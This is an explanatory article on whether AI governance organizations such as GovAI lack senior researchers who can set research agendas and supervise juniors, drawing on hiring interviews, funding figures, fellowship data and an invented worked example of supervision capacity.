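# The shortage of senior researchers who can supervise juniors in AI governance organizations

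## AI governance organizations and how people enter them

AI governance organizations hear from many more able newcomers than they can take on. Many of the people who run and fund these organizations say there are too few experienced researchers to guide those newcomers.

AI governance means the norms, laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, along with the research and advice that inform them. People in the field work in specialist nonprofits, think tanks, universities, government bodies and AI companies. The reported shortage concerns the ability to decide which questions deserve study and the ability to supervise the people who study them.

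### GovAI and what it produces

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a useful example because it publishes figures on its staff and applicants. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it in 2018 inside the university's Future of Humanity Institute. GovAI counts two earlier groups as its predecessors, one at Yale from 2016 and one at Oxford from 2017, which is why its director wrote at the start of 2026 that it had been founded ten years earlier. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and changed its legal form. It explained at the time that it was leaving because Dafoe had the opportunity to take a senior role at the AI company DeepMind, and the university would not let him hold both posts.

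Most of what GovAI produces is written analysis for officials and companies. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) includes a study in which Amelia Michael, who joined as a visiting researcher in 2025, compared the costs of building and running a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates and in the United States. The total costs were similar, so cost alone probably does not explain why American firms are building in the Gulf. Luca Righetti developed a way to estimate the risk of an epidemic from AI companies' tests of their models' biological knowledge. Staff also do work that does not become a paper. Markus Anderljung, who directs policy and research, served as a vice-chair in drafting the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and several staff were seconded to a British government department or to the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization.

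The research areas cover how AI companies should manage risk, which threats from AI the evidence supports, what AI will do to labour markets and growth, how states compete over it, how to regulate the most capable models, and what technical tools governance needs. Each is too broad to be a single project. GovAI asks, for example, "What strategies are different states using to compete in AI?" That question could occupy a department for a decade, so someone has to narrow it to a part that can be studied in three months.

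GovAI is small but grew in 2025. It ended the year with 40 full-time staff, up from around 30, and spent $11.9 million, almost double what it spent in 2024. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people, and 11 new research scholars joined in one-year visiting posts.

### Juniors, seniors and research managers

Researchers at GovAI hold one of three main ranks. The titles can be confusing because a seasonal fellow is a trainee, while a research fellow is an experienced staff member.

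| Rank | Term | Usual pay in London | Choice of work | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal fellow | Three months | £12,000 for the term | One project, settled with a supervisor's help | Weekly meetings with a supervisor and a research manager |
| Research scholar | One year, not renewable | £75,000–£95,000 a year | Free to pursue several projects | A supervisor weekly or fortnightly, a mentor and a research manager |
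| Research fellow | Two years, renewable | £84,000–£103,500 a year | Sets and carries out a research agenda | Light direction from a senior research fellow or a leader; supervises juniors |

The first rank is a fellowship, which in this field usually means a paid placement, often about three months long, in which a newcomer does a project under a supervisor. Research scholar is a middle rank. GovAI's *Research Scholar* posting advertises considerable freedom, and past scholars have used the year to start an organization or work inside government, but every scholar still has a supervisor.

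A junior researcher is someone early in the field, whatever their age, who needs regular guidance on what to study and how. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* sets out a timetable for guiding seasonal fellows. They spend the first two weeks exploring the field and settling on a proposal, and the other ten carrying it out. In an ordinary week, a fellow meets their supervisor to discuss the substance of the work. The fellow usually also attends a seminar and a meeting where fellows comment on one another's unfinished drafts, and may attend a question-and-answer session with an outside expert. Fellows spend the remaining hours reading, analysing and writing, working towards a report, a journal article or sometimes a blog post.

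The fellow also meets weekly with a research manager, who helps researchers with planning, feedback and deadlines but does not necessarily lead research. According to GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* posting, each manager looks after 10 to 15 fellows in a cohort of 40 to 50, makes sure they set clear goals and timelines, and helps them look for their next job. The supervisor is still mainly responsible for judging the work itself. GovAI prefers research managers to have research experience but does not require it. The role pays £83,000 to £105,000, about what GovAI pays research fellows.

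A senior researcher's week is less regular. The first duties in GovAI's *Research Fellow* posting are to define a research agenda, carry it out and bring new people onto the topic. The fellow may also brief policymakers, write original research, organize events and help assess job candidates, and is expected to supervise juniors such as the seasonal fellows. Fellows have to choose their own research questions, and GovAI tests for this ability before hiring by requiring candidates who reach the paid work test to write a detailed agenda for their first two years.

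"Senior" in this field describes what a person can do: choose worthwhile questions, work without guidance and guide others. Years of employment are a poor measure of this. GovAI's seasonal fellows, who do three months of supervised work in London, have included people with long careers, among them senior government officials, senior academics and a Nobel Peace Prize nominee. The word is used similarly in technical AI safety, the neighbouring field that tries to make AI systems behave as intended. MATS Research, which runs a large fellowship in that field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that organizations without time to train anybody wanted people who could set an agenda and contribute at once with minimal supervision. Only a minority of the interviews concerned governance.

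People with long experience in other fields can still find it hard to enter AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with thirteen people who had worked for an average of 15 years in technology, policy, law and similar fields, and who described entering AI safety as their most complicated career change. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Most of the interviewees had come forward after an earlier article on the same theme, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated applicants. Some may have lacked the judgement that employers wanted, while others may have had it but met interviewers who could not recognize it. Three organizations admitted that they had trouble assessing credentials from outside the field.

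People with relevant outside experience can rise quickly. John Halstead joined GovAI as a research scholar, became a research fellow and by early 2026 led its threat modelling team. GovAI's leaders said the reason was his extensive experience of threat modelling and of running research teams.

### Think tanks, programmes and funders

Older think tanks, which study public policy and publish proposals, bring in juniors differently. According to the University of Virginia's guidance for its economics students, research assistants draft documents, keep databases and answer correspondence for more senior colleagues. Research associates, who usually have a graduate degree, plan and present research. Promotion beyond research associate normally requires a doctorate or deep specialist knowledge, and many juniors leave for graduate school or another employer after two or three years.

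A research assistant works on a question that a senior colleague has already done the hard work of choosing, so the colleague can simply hand out tasks. A seasonal fellow at GovAI has their own project by the third week and needs help choosing the question as well as carrying out the research. This lets newcomers try independent work early, but it takes more attention from experienced researchers, who are already in short supply.

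Several programmes besides GovAI's are similar. ERA (2025) runs a funded eight-week fellowship in Cambridge that covers both technical and governance projects. GovAI has also added a track for people whose work is not research. Its projects come from GovAI and partner organizations, which in the previous round included Britain's AI Security Institute (GovAI, *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, 2026). Some routes require less commitment, such as GovAI's remote policy course, which 16 people completed in 2025 alongside their jobs or studies. People in the field call these efforts field-building, which means using courses, fellowships, grants and recruitment to increase the number and skill of people working on a subject.

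Philanthropists fund much of the work of AI governance organizations. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It has directed more than $4 billion to various causes since 2014, working mainly with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a rough table of donors, it accounts for about $400 million of the roughly $550 million given to AI safety in 2025. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, accounts for $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, for $35 million. All three supported GovAI in 2025.

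Those sums cover AI safety as a whole, and the share that goes to governance is hard to separate out. The same is true of the growth figures in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which reports $168 million committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Still, funding for governance has clearly grown. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* entry, GovAI had received nearly $3 million in total from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. That is about a quarter of what GovAI now spends in a year.

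Junior researchers still need senior support even when grants are available. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, offered grants for research, training and mentorship, and organizations' general operations. For research projects, the funder generally looked for a leader with a record of high-quality work and a link to an established institution. It would consider people without such a record if the project was especially well defined, and recommended that they name experienced advisers.

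Much of the discussion about these topics takes place on the EA Forum, the website of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Employers, grantmakers and disappointed applicants all post there. The posts are candid but unrepresentative, since a few organizations write a great deal and most write nothing.

### How many newcomers there are

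GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 in 2024. It took 81 seasonal fellows (the director's introduction to the annual report gives 74), a rise of 125 per cent, which implies about 36 in 2024. The share of applicants accepted therefore rose slightly, from roughly 0.4 to 0.45 per cent, but the number of people turned away almost doubled.

An application is weak evidence of ability. Recruiters in *New talent is coming to AI safety* complained of applications written by AI and of applicants who could not discuss the experience on their résumés during a call. But one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to advance immediately. If one in fifty of GovAI's applications came from someone of that standard, there would be 360 such applications for 81 places.

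*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) has the best available count for the field as a whole, with roughly 15 to 20 fellowships that focus on extreme risks from AI and prepare people for governance and policy work. The number of people who finish them each year is a guess, "in the mid-hundreds". Technical research fellowships are a separate and much larger stream, with 2,000 to 2,500 graduates expected in 2026. The reviewer had been around the field for only four months, and compiled the review in April 2026 from about three years of posts and documents and a few interviews. The reviewer also warned that almost no public information exists on what governance organizations need when they hire.

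Most of the governance fellowships in the review had plenty of applications, yet at least a few accepted fewer people than they had room for. The reviewer thought this might mean that applicants who meet the basic requirements are hard to find, but also suspected that programs miss good people when they select in a hurry. Both explanations could be true, and neither involves a shortage of supervisors.

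Supply on this scale is fairly new. An earlier forum post, *AI strategy career pipeline*, lamented that in one year three organizations had dropped their summer research programmes and almost no governance courses were running. The post blamed this partly on funding and mentorship constraints, but more on organizations not prioritizing early-career people.

The best data on what graduates do next come from GovAI, where about 60 per cent hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after the fellowship. Most of the rest are in graduate study, temporary posts or other fields. If graduates of every programme did as well, a few hundred people a year would settle into the field, though this is a generous assumption given how selective GovAI is. GovAI itself can hire few of them. For 2026 it planned to host around 100 seasonal fellows and 18 to 20 research scholars, and to enlarge its research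 team of 17 by 25 to 50 per cent, or four to nine people.

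## The shortage of people who can set a research agenda

Setting a research agenda means deciding which questions a group should study and turning them into projects that others can carry out. Supervising means guiding the people who do those projects. Employers often want a senior hire to do both, but a person can be good at one and poor at the other.

A researcher can set an agenda without supervising anyone. She might notice that a planned AI law depends on a number nobody has estimated, explain why it matters and outline a study to estimate it. If she works alone and never reads a junior's draft, her group gains good questions but no extra supervision. A colleague might meet four juniors every week, find the weak step in each argument and help them all finish on time, yet have little idea what they should study next. He can guide them only while someone else supplies the questions.

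When GovAI recruits research fellows, it lists "strong judgment about research prioritization" separately from motivation to mentor others. People in technical AI safety call this judgment "research taste". MATS Research defines it as the ability to identify promising directions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance, and considers it perhaps the hardest skill to develop.

### From a vague question to a project

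Ben Garfinkel, who now directs GovAI, described a question that needs this ability in a note to Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), a post on the EA Forum. The question is how AI could plausibly develop and how the policy implications differ in each case. AI might improve steadily, as machinery did during the industrial revolution, or jump suddenly to systems that outdo people at nearly everything. Garfinkel thought something in between was more likely. Several well-known thinkers had their own visions of the future but struggled to explain them to one another, partly because their terms were so vague. Garfinkel wanted scenarios clear enough for people to say that a policy would help in A and B but not in C.

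A junior would struggle to start on that question. It could be a project in economics, computer science or the history of technology, and it has no obvious end point.

*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, shows one way to break down a broad question. In 2023 the office picked five factors that were both important and highly uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and geopolitics. For each factor it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. Staff checked every outcome against the others and discarded the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the exercise.

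The choice of factors affects all the later work. The 2023 version treated job losses as part of adoption, which mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. Reviewers commented on the scheme, and the office made job losses a sixth factor in the 2026 version. A junior who had spent three months carefully studying "adoption" under the old scheme could still have confused the two.

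The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) considers only how capable AI might become. It describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and concludes that the evidence cannot rule out any of them.

Once such scenarios exist, a junior can take on a small piece of the original question. The British scenarios include Open Frontier, in which AI progress slows but security measures struggle to contain many harms, some of them from models that anyone can download. In another, Transformation Economy, AI takes over most tasks and many people lose their jobs. A supervisor could offer a junior projects like these:

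| Project | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Would a law that covers only the largest models prevent the harms in Open Frontier? | Trace the law's effects step by step through the scenario | A list of gaps in the law |
| Which British industries would lose the most work in Transformation Economy? | Combine estimates of the tasks AI can do with data on each industry's workforce | A ranking of industries |
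| What would show by 2028 that progress was accelerating? | Compare the OECD paper's descriptions with existing tests of AI systems | A short list of warning signs |

Methods for the first two already exist. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends trying to write a plausible scenario in which a proposal makes the world better, and seeing where the proposal runs into trouble. GovAI researchers matched AI's abilities to the staff of US companies and found that language models could directly affect an average of 17 per cent of a company's tasks.

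Each of these projects has a clear end point, but an experienced person still has to choose the factors, know that a suitable method exists, and judge whether anyone would use the answer.

### Flynn's 2017 argument

Flynn thought that questions like Garfinkel's were holding up the whole field. At the time Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had been the institute's main recruiter for over a year. The argument runs as follows:

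1. A good strategy for advanced AI depends on large, tangled questions whose basic concepts are still unclear. Flynn's examples included how arms races work and how openly researchers should share their results.
2. Very few people can turn such questions into ones that others can study. Flynn called this work disentanglement research and named the philosopher Nick Bostrom as someone excellent at it. Flynn had tried it and failed, and thought it was a separate aptitude, like a gift for languages. The only good sign that someone could do it was that they had done it before.
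3. Most concrete policy work has to wait until these people make progress. It was unclear, for example, whether governments should set up national AI laboratories or make developers strictly liable for accidents. Mistakes would be hard to undo, because campaigners cannot easily win a law that is the opposite of one they have just lobbied for.
4. Most people who want to help, including extremely talented ones, therefore cannot contribute directly yet.

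Flynn advised these people to build skills and careers elsewhere in the meantime. A single advance in disentanglement might create work for dozens or hundreds of them.

Flynn ranked a lack of institutional capacity second, as a smaller problem that made the first one worse. The main examples were vacancies for managers and administrators, so the post is weak evidence about a shortage of supervisors. One reviewer of a draft thought the two problems were connected, because the field badly needed new institutions but nobody could know which ones to build before answering more of the basic questions.

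The reviewers also disagreed about how many well-defined questions remained and how much answering them would help. Much of the argument depends on this, because if there were plenty of useful, well-defined questions, talented newcomers could have started on those while others worked on the poorly defined ones.

One commenter objected that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, which people come to understand mainly by experience. The commenter, who knew the medical establishment, predicted that ten clever outsiders theorizing about it would produce nonsense that an experienced insider could refute in minutes. On this view there was still a shortage, but the field needed researchers who had worked in or with institutions more than it needed the gifted conceptual analysts Flynn was looking for. Later evidence gives this some support. The governance employers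 in the MATS interviews said the main gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government, though only a few such employers were interviewed.

Another commenter, with an inside view of AI policy, argued against waiting. China had already published a national AI strategy, and think tanks in Washington were hiring. If careful researchers stayed silent, the commenter said, less careful people would write the policies and gain lasting influence by being early. Acting early would also let people make small, reversible mistakes and learn from them while less was at stake. A third reader doubted the questions would ever become clear enough, and suggested trying policies and improving them with experience.

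The third step of the argument looks weakest in hindsight. The European Union, California and New York adopted legal requirements for AI developers before the strategic questions were settled, and researchers who had held back would have had little say in those requirements. But Flynn's worry about mistakes that are hard to reverse still applies to them. The post is now marked "No longer endorsed" without explanation, so it is unclear which steps Flynn came to reject.

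Some readers complained that they could not tell what disentanglement research was. One asked for three examples, and another proposed that Bostrom design a short essay test so people could find out whether they had the skill. GovAI now requires candidates to write a two-year research agenda, which is a demanding version of the same idea.

### Why money did not solve the problem

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI governance grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explained in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) why it was difficult for a rich funder to remedy a scarcity of good questions by paying more people to find and answer them. Since about 2015, the funder had struggled to find enough grants that met its standards, which Muehlhauser attributed to three bottlenecks.

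First, few people were sympathetic to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is one of the most important moral priorities. Muehlhauser estimated that a few thousand people worldwide were primarily longtermists, and far fewer had the skills and interest to work on AI governance.

The second was a lack of clarity about which goals to pursue. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field and found very little agreement, even on whether faster AI progress would make an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, more or less likely.

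The third was that it was hard to design research projects that would clarify these goals if the people doing the research were not longtermists themselves. This matters because a funder without enough experts of its own can normally commission research from a university. The researchers do not need to share its aims as long as the funder can tell them exactly what to find out.

Suppose a longtermist funder wants to know whether governments should require licences for large clusters of AI chips. An economist might sensibly estimate how licences would affect prices and investment over the next five years, but the funder mainly wants to know whether licences would make a catastrophe less likely, possibly decades from now. The economist's report could be excellent and still barely help. Muehlhauser thought the usual difficulty was that people approach a question differently depending on which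 outcomes they have in mind. In a minority of cases, the research itself could also spread dangerous information.

The funder could write more detailed instructions, but that takes someone who understands both the subject and the funder's aims. Those people are scarce, and a larger budget does not give them more time. The funder also cannot skip the research and pay for action, because it does not know which actions would help.

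This was a shortage by one funder's standards. Open Philanthropy made only grants it expected to do enough good per dollar, and most of its AI governance money still went to people who, as far as Muehlhauser knew, were not longtermists. A funder with nearer-term aims would have found it easier to commission useful work.

By April 2023 the second bottleneck had eased. On Open Philanthropy's website, Muehlhauser tentatively recommended twelve goals for American policy, including tracking advanced chips, requiring a licence to develop the most capable models and making companies report certain incidents. But as far as Muehlhauser knew, nobody had worked out any of the twelve in enough detail for a government to adopt it immediately.

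### What employers wanted in 2023

Employers were looking for people to do that kind of detailed work. For *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023), Sam Clarke interviewed people who were hiring at research organizations, think tanks and AI companies. All of them were interested in candidates for what Clarke called policy development, or producing concrete proposals for what governments or AI companies should do.

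In Clarke's description, a finished policy proposal names the office that should act, the legal authority it should use, the regulation it should introduce and the technical details, as well as what could go wrong and how to limit the damage. Writing one takes an unusual combination of skills, since it requires both judging whether the policy would do more good than harm and knowing how the institution works in practice. Opportunities to influence policy were becoming more frequent, so demand for this work was high, but very few people could do it.

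GovAI and Rethink Priorities, another research organization, wanted researchers who could develop a valuable agenda and carry it out. GovAI especially wanted people who could work very independently. Rethink Priorities hoped to hire people to work on the computing power behind AI, the governance of AI companies, China, and American regulation. It had already chosen these areas, but it needed people who could choose good questions within them.

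Clarke also spoke to two people about technical work that supports governance, and heard about a problem much like Muehlhauser's third bottleneck. Organizations can hire outside specialists for some of this work, but many important questions are hard to define well enough to hand over. One example was "how good will decentralised AI training get?" Decentralized training spreads the work over many small groups of computers instead of one large data centre. An engineer would first need to know whether "good" means cheap, fast or hard for a government to detect, because each would lead to a different study. Clarifying or changing the question is part of the job, so the job requires someone with both technical expertise and a sense of strategy.

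Some employers said junior researchers could be better at breaking complex questions into useful parts. They also thought juniors spent too much effort learning who was working on what in AI governance, and too little learning facts about law, policymaking and technology. This fits the objection that Flynn undervalued knowledge of institutions.

Clarke described the study's sample only as "a small number of people", and a reader who asked how many got no reply under the post. The interviews recorded what employers said they wanted, which may differ from whom they later hired. Even so, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no other public post on governance hiring that was nearly as comprehensive. It also warned that the situation might have changed a lot since 2023.

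The main sources are also closely connected. Garfinkel and Muehlhauser both commented on drafts of Flynn's post, and Garfinkel gave Clarke feedback and guidance on the research. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

### Whether policymakers now supply the questions

New laws have given researchers some much clearer questions. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so regulators need to know how many models that will cover. Researchers could start on this question without having to clarify it first, because the law already specified what to count. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a GovAI study, forecast with 90 per cent confidence that between 103 and 306 models would be above the threshold by the end of 2028.

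GovAI received more requests for expert advice from companies and government bodies in 2025. It expects much of its risk management research in 2026 to focus on how companies can meet the new requirements in California, New York and the EU.

However, clear questions were available before these laws. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021) collected suggestions from people at GovAI for juniors who did not know what to work on. Some of the projects would take a few months and others several years. Barnett and Scher (2025) published a catalogue of research questions, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risks from AI.

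A junior can therefore find a well-defined question fairly easily, but it is harder to know which one is worth three months of work. Anderljung and Carlier did not claim that their suggestions were top priorities, and each suggestion reflected only the view of the person who wrote it. Barnett and Scher chose their questions on the assumption that AI development is likely to end in catastrophe unless it changes course, so someone who rejects that assumption would probably choose different ones.

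Laws do not remove the need for this judgement either. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also considered a threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. That rule would capture a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, while the number captured by a fixed threshold would grow every year. The forecast helps a regulator compare the two rules, but the choice also depends on whether models remain dangerous once they are no longer among the largest, and on how many companies the regulator can realistically oversee.

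Experienced people also still disagree about some major policies. Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, written for the AI Futures Project, expressed full confidence in only a few specific policies, including a congressional committee on advanced AI and a register of AI chips. The project's staff disagreed about whether chip export controls were good or bad. Muehlhauser described similar disagreement in 2021.

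Most of the technical organizations in the MATS interviews expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine work. If governance research changes in the same way, a longer list of clear questions may help juniors less than it would have in 2017, because well-defined projects are likely to be the easiest to give to AI.

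## The shortage of people who can supervise

An organization can take on only as many juniors as its experienced staff have time to guide, even if it has a good list of research questions. That number is its supervision capacity. If the organization takes on more, each junior gets less help or the seniors have less time for their own research.

### What a supervisor does

Anderljung (2020) described this work in *AMA*, a question-and-answer thread on the EA Forum. Anderljung was then a project manager at GovAI and spent part of the week on what GovAI called research management. This included checking that projects were on schedule, giving detailed feedback, deciding where to publish and sometimes co-writing the paper. GovAI now divides these tasks between supervisors and research managers.

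Anderljung thought the most important requirement for a supervisor was probably understanding the research. A supervisor should know how a project connects to neighbouring questions and why it matters, and should ideally be able to do some of the work. Gaining this understanding often takes a lot of reading and many conversations with people in the field, so an organization cannot turn a capable administrator into a supervisor in a few weeks. Common sense and wide interests also help a supervisor notice when a project is heading for trouble or when researchers elsewhere have already done half of it.

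Supervisors also pass on habits of thought. Newcomers may learn mainly from them how to judge their own confidence and admit what they do not know. Supervisors need people skills too, because they have to work out what motivates each researcher and what gets in their way, and sometimes deal with conflicts between collaborators.

Anderljung also said that a good research manager enjoys dabbling in many questions more than answering one in depth, and does not mind when the researchers get the attention. Someone who became senior by spending years on a single problem may not enjoy managing.

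Much of a supervisor's advice is simple but saves a beginner a lot of time. GovAI often asked people, for example new fellows, to write down at least five research ideas and rate each one for fit, importance, excitement and tractability (how easy it would be to make progress). Anderljung also told researchers to decide at the start what they would produce, because reworking a piece from one style into another could often take up to 20 hours, or half a working week, and a seasonal fellow has only ten weeks for a project.

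### Why seniors may do too little of it

Senior researchers often have little to show for supervising. A researcher who spends a day on her own policy brief has a better brief with her name on it, but if she spends that day on a junior's draft, the junior gets the credit. The larger benefit comes years later, when the junior can work alone, perhaps for a different employer. Because the benefits are slow and hard to see, supervision is easy to neglect, even when a few hours of a senior's time each month would make a big difference to a newcomer.

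Supervisors do benefit, because they find out whether they are good at managing people and may get help with a question they care about. How much help they get depends on who chose the question. Anderljung advised beginners to support a senior person's existing agenda, for example as a research assistant, because this is much easier than persuading the senior person to help with the beginner's own idea. GovAI's research fellowships let newcomers choose their own projects, so supervisors there may get less help with their own work.

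Supervision also competes with the seniors' other duties, such as the research agendas that GovAI expects its research fellows to carry out.

### An illustrative example

A small calculation shows how supervision could limit hiring. All the numbers are invented.

If an organization has five senior researchers who can each spend 12 hours a week on supervision, it has 60 hours a week in total. If each junior needs 4 hours a week, including meetings and reading drafts, the organization can take 15 juniors. If 300 people apply, it can accept 5 per cent of them. A donor's offer to pay for 30 juniors would not raise this limit, because each junior would then get only 2 hours a week.

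Supervision capacity grows slowly. If one junior in five later becomes a supervisor, an intake of 15 produces three. If one of the original five seniors has left by then, the organization has seven supervisors, who can guide 21 juniors. If three have left, it can take no more juniors than before. The organization gains nothing if all three new supervisors find jobs elsewhere, though the field as a whole still benefits.

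Some other changes would have a quicker effect:

| Change | Supervision | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60 hours, 4 per junior | 15 |
| A donor pays for 30 juniors | 60 hours, 4 per junior | 15 |
| A research manager takes over one hour per junior | 60 hours from seniors, 3 per junior | 20 |
| New assistants free 4 more hours a week for each senior | 80 hours, 4 per junior | 20 |
| Ten outside experts each take one junior | 60 hours from seniors, plus the experts' time | 25 |
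| Only 12 applicants are good enough | 48 of the 60 hours used | 12 |

An organization can therefore raise the limit by paying for a research manager or for help with the seniors' other work, if it can find suitable people. If only 12 applicants are good enough, extra supervisors make no difference.

GovAI's *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, a job posting from early 2026, describes London cohorts of about 45 fellows. If each fellow needed the four hours a week in the example, a cohort would need 180 hours of supervision a week, or 12 hours from each of 15 seniors. GovAI's whole research team is 17 people, who also have their own research to do. GovAI therefore recruits supervisors from its wider network as well as its staff, and finding them is part of the research managers' job.

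### What employers told MATS

The clearest public case that supervisors are scarce is a 2026 MATS report based on 23 interviews. John Teichman conducted and analysed all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS Research used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organizations, which included think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, funders and government bodies. The interviewees were typically founders, hiring managers or leaders of teams and programmes. Teichman described the report as a synthesis of impressions and mostly did not say how many interviewees held each view.

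According to the report, technical organizations have too few senior people who can supervise others well. Each of them can guide only a limited number of juniors before the quality suffers, even when there is money to hire more. Organizations that cannot spare time for training therefore hire only people who need very little of it, which MATS calls "hyper-selectivity".

This makes hiring mistakes more harmful. In the example above, a recruit who turns out to need eight hours of supervision a week instead of four takes up another junior's place. A good publication is poor evidence of how much help a candidate will need, since a supervisor may have chosen the question and repaired the argument. A former colleague is a better source because they know how much help the candidate needed.

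According to MATS, the strongest signal in hiring is a recommendation from someone who has worked with the candidate and whose standards the employer knows. Employers learn more from this than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They learn little from ordinary academic references because, as MATS's report puts it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Reliance on recommendations makes it harder for newcomers to get started. They need a respected supervisor to vouch for them, but supervisors are scarce, so few newcomers get to work with one. This reliance could also explain why some of the experienced professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* struggled to find jobs, since their former colleagues were mostly unknown to AI safety employers.

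Not every employer had this problem. Some larger, well-established organizations clearly had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them, so more supervisors would not have helped.

The report is weaker evidence of a shortage in governance organizations. Its summary applies the shortage to AI safety organizations in general, but the fuller discussion covers it only as a problem at technical ones. The few governance interviews pointed instead to the lack of policy knowledge and government experience mentioned earlier. Many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what powers regulators have.

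People can learn some of this from books, but MATS reports that much of the rest, such as when to propose something and how to work with both parties, takes direct experience through mentorships and internships in government. Juniors may therefore need guidance from people who have worked in government, which a think tank with good researchers may be unable to provide. A former official who can teach them how a congressional office works might not be able to supervise a research project.

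MATS concludes in its report that fellowships are valuable to employers because they let employers observe candidates over a longer period. MATS has an interest in this conclusion because it runs a fellowship. The conclusion could still be right, but it would be more convincing from an organization that did not train candidates.

BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* gives some support from a broader group of employers. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, spoke to hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. These managers had most trouble finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks from AI. Employers with no time to supervise would want staff who can work independently, but so would most employers, so this preference alone does not show that supervisors are scarce.

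### Evidence from governance organizations

Clarke reported in *Some talent needs in AI governance* (2023) that Rethink Priorities had recently hired a research manager, and that the lack of one had been "a bottleneck to their growth". That one sentence is the most direct evidence from a governance employer. Clarke did not say how long the post had been empty or how many researchers the organization could add once someone filled it.

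More recent evidence shows that governance organizations want research managers, but not how hard such managers are to find. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists research and programme managers among the field's most sought-after roles, alongside operations and communications staff and people who work with policymakers. GovAI's advertisement for the next round adds little because it repeats the list word for word. Both pages advertise a fellowship that prepares people for these roles.

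GovAI has been recruiting people who can supervise researchers. In its 2025 job posting *Research Manager*, it sought someone to help it grow from about 15 full-time researchers to more than 25. It promoted Aquila Hassan to the role and planned to add another research manager in 2026.

When GovAI advertised for a manager for its fellowships in early 2026, it said it would consider promising applicants for a more junior post if they were not ready for the role. This may mean it expected few fully qualified candidates, but it could equally be a sensible way to train people for the job.

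LawAI's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) provides similar evidence. LawAI, a nonprofit that studies law and AI, had two research managers and was recruiting another to support its growing number of researchers in the United States. One of the managers, Janna Tay, had come from private legal practice. Organizations may therefore find some research managers outside the field, which would make a shortage of managers easier to fix than a shortage of experienced AI governance researchers.

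*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reached a stronger conclusion, that research managers are particularly hard to find. But the review said this in its section on technical research. It also largely restates the same evidence, since it relied heavily on MATS for its information about talent and cited BlueDot's research as support.

Governance fellowships are very selective, but this is poor evidence of a shortage of supervisors. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, or about 0.5 per cent, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025). GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* (2026) gives an acceptance rate of only 0.2 per cent in Washington. Acceptance rates fall whenever more people apply, even if none of the extra applicants are suitable. LawAI received 4,971 applications for its summer fellowship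 in 2025, several times as many as the year before, but that increase is not evidence of whether it has enough supervisors.

Organizations turning away people they wanted would be stronger evidence of a shortage. In 2020, well before the recent surge in applications, Anderljung said that GovAI got "a lot more good applications than we're able to take on", but did not say whether it was short of supervisors, money or office space.

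GovAI's growth suggests that supervision capacity can expand faster than the example implies. In 2025, GovAI more than doubled its intake of seasonal fellows. It credited this to the growth of its talent development team to four people, including a fellowship coordinator in Washington and two junior research managers in London. It also hired more operations staff to support over 100 fellows. The research team grew too, which may have provided more supervisors.

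A programme can expand like this partly because a fellowship lasts only three months. An outside expert may agree to meet a fellow once a week for that long, but is unlikely to supervise another organization's permanent employee for years. The limit on permanent junior jobs could therefore be much tighter than the limit on fellowships, and this would not be visible in GovAI's figures.

### Unfilled places and willing mentors

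As mentioned earlier, at least a few governance fellowships did not fill all their places. If they had supervisors available, their selection standards limited them more than their supervision capacity did.

Suppose the organization in the example accepts only juniors who need two hours of supervision a week. It now has room for 30, but only ten of its 300 applicants are that independent. They use 20 of the 60 available hours, which leaves enough time for ten more juniors who need four hours each. An outsider who saw how selective the organization was might wrongly assume that its seniors were overworked.

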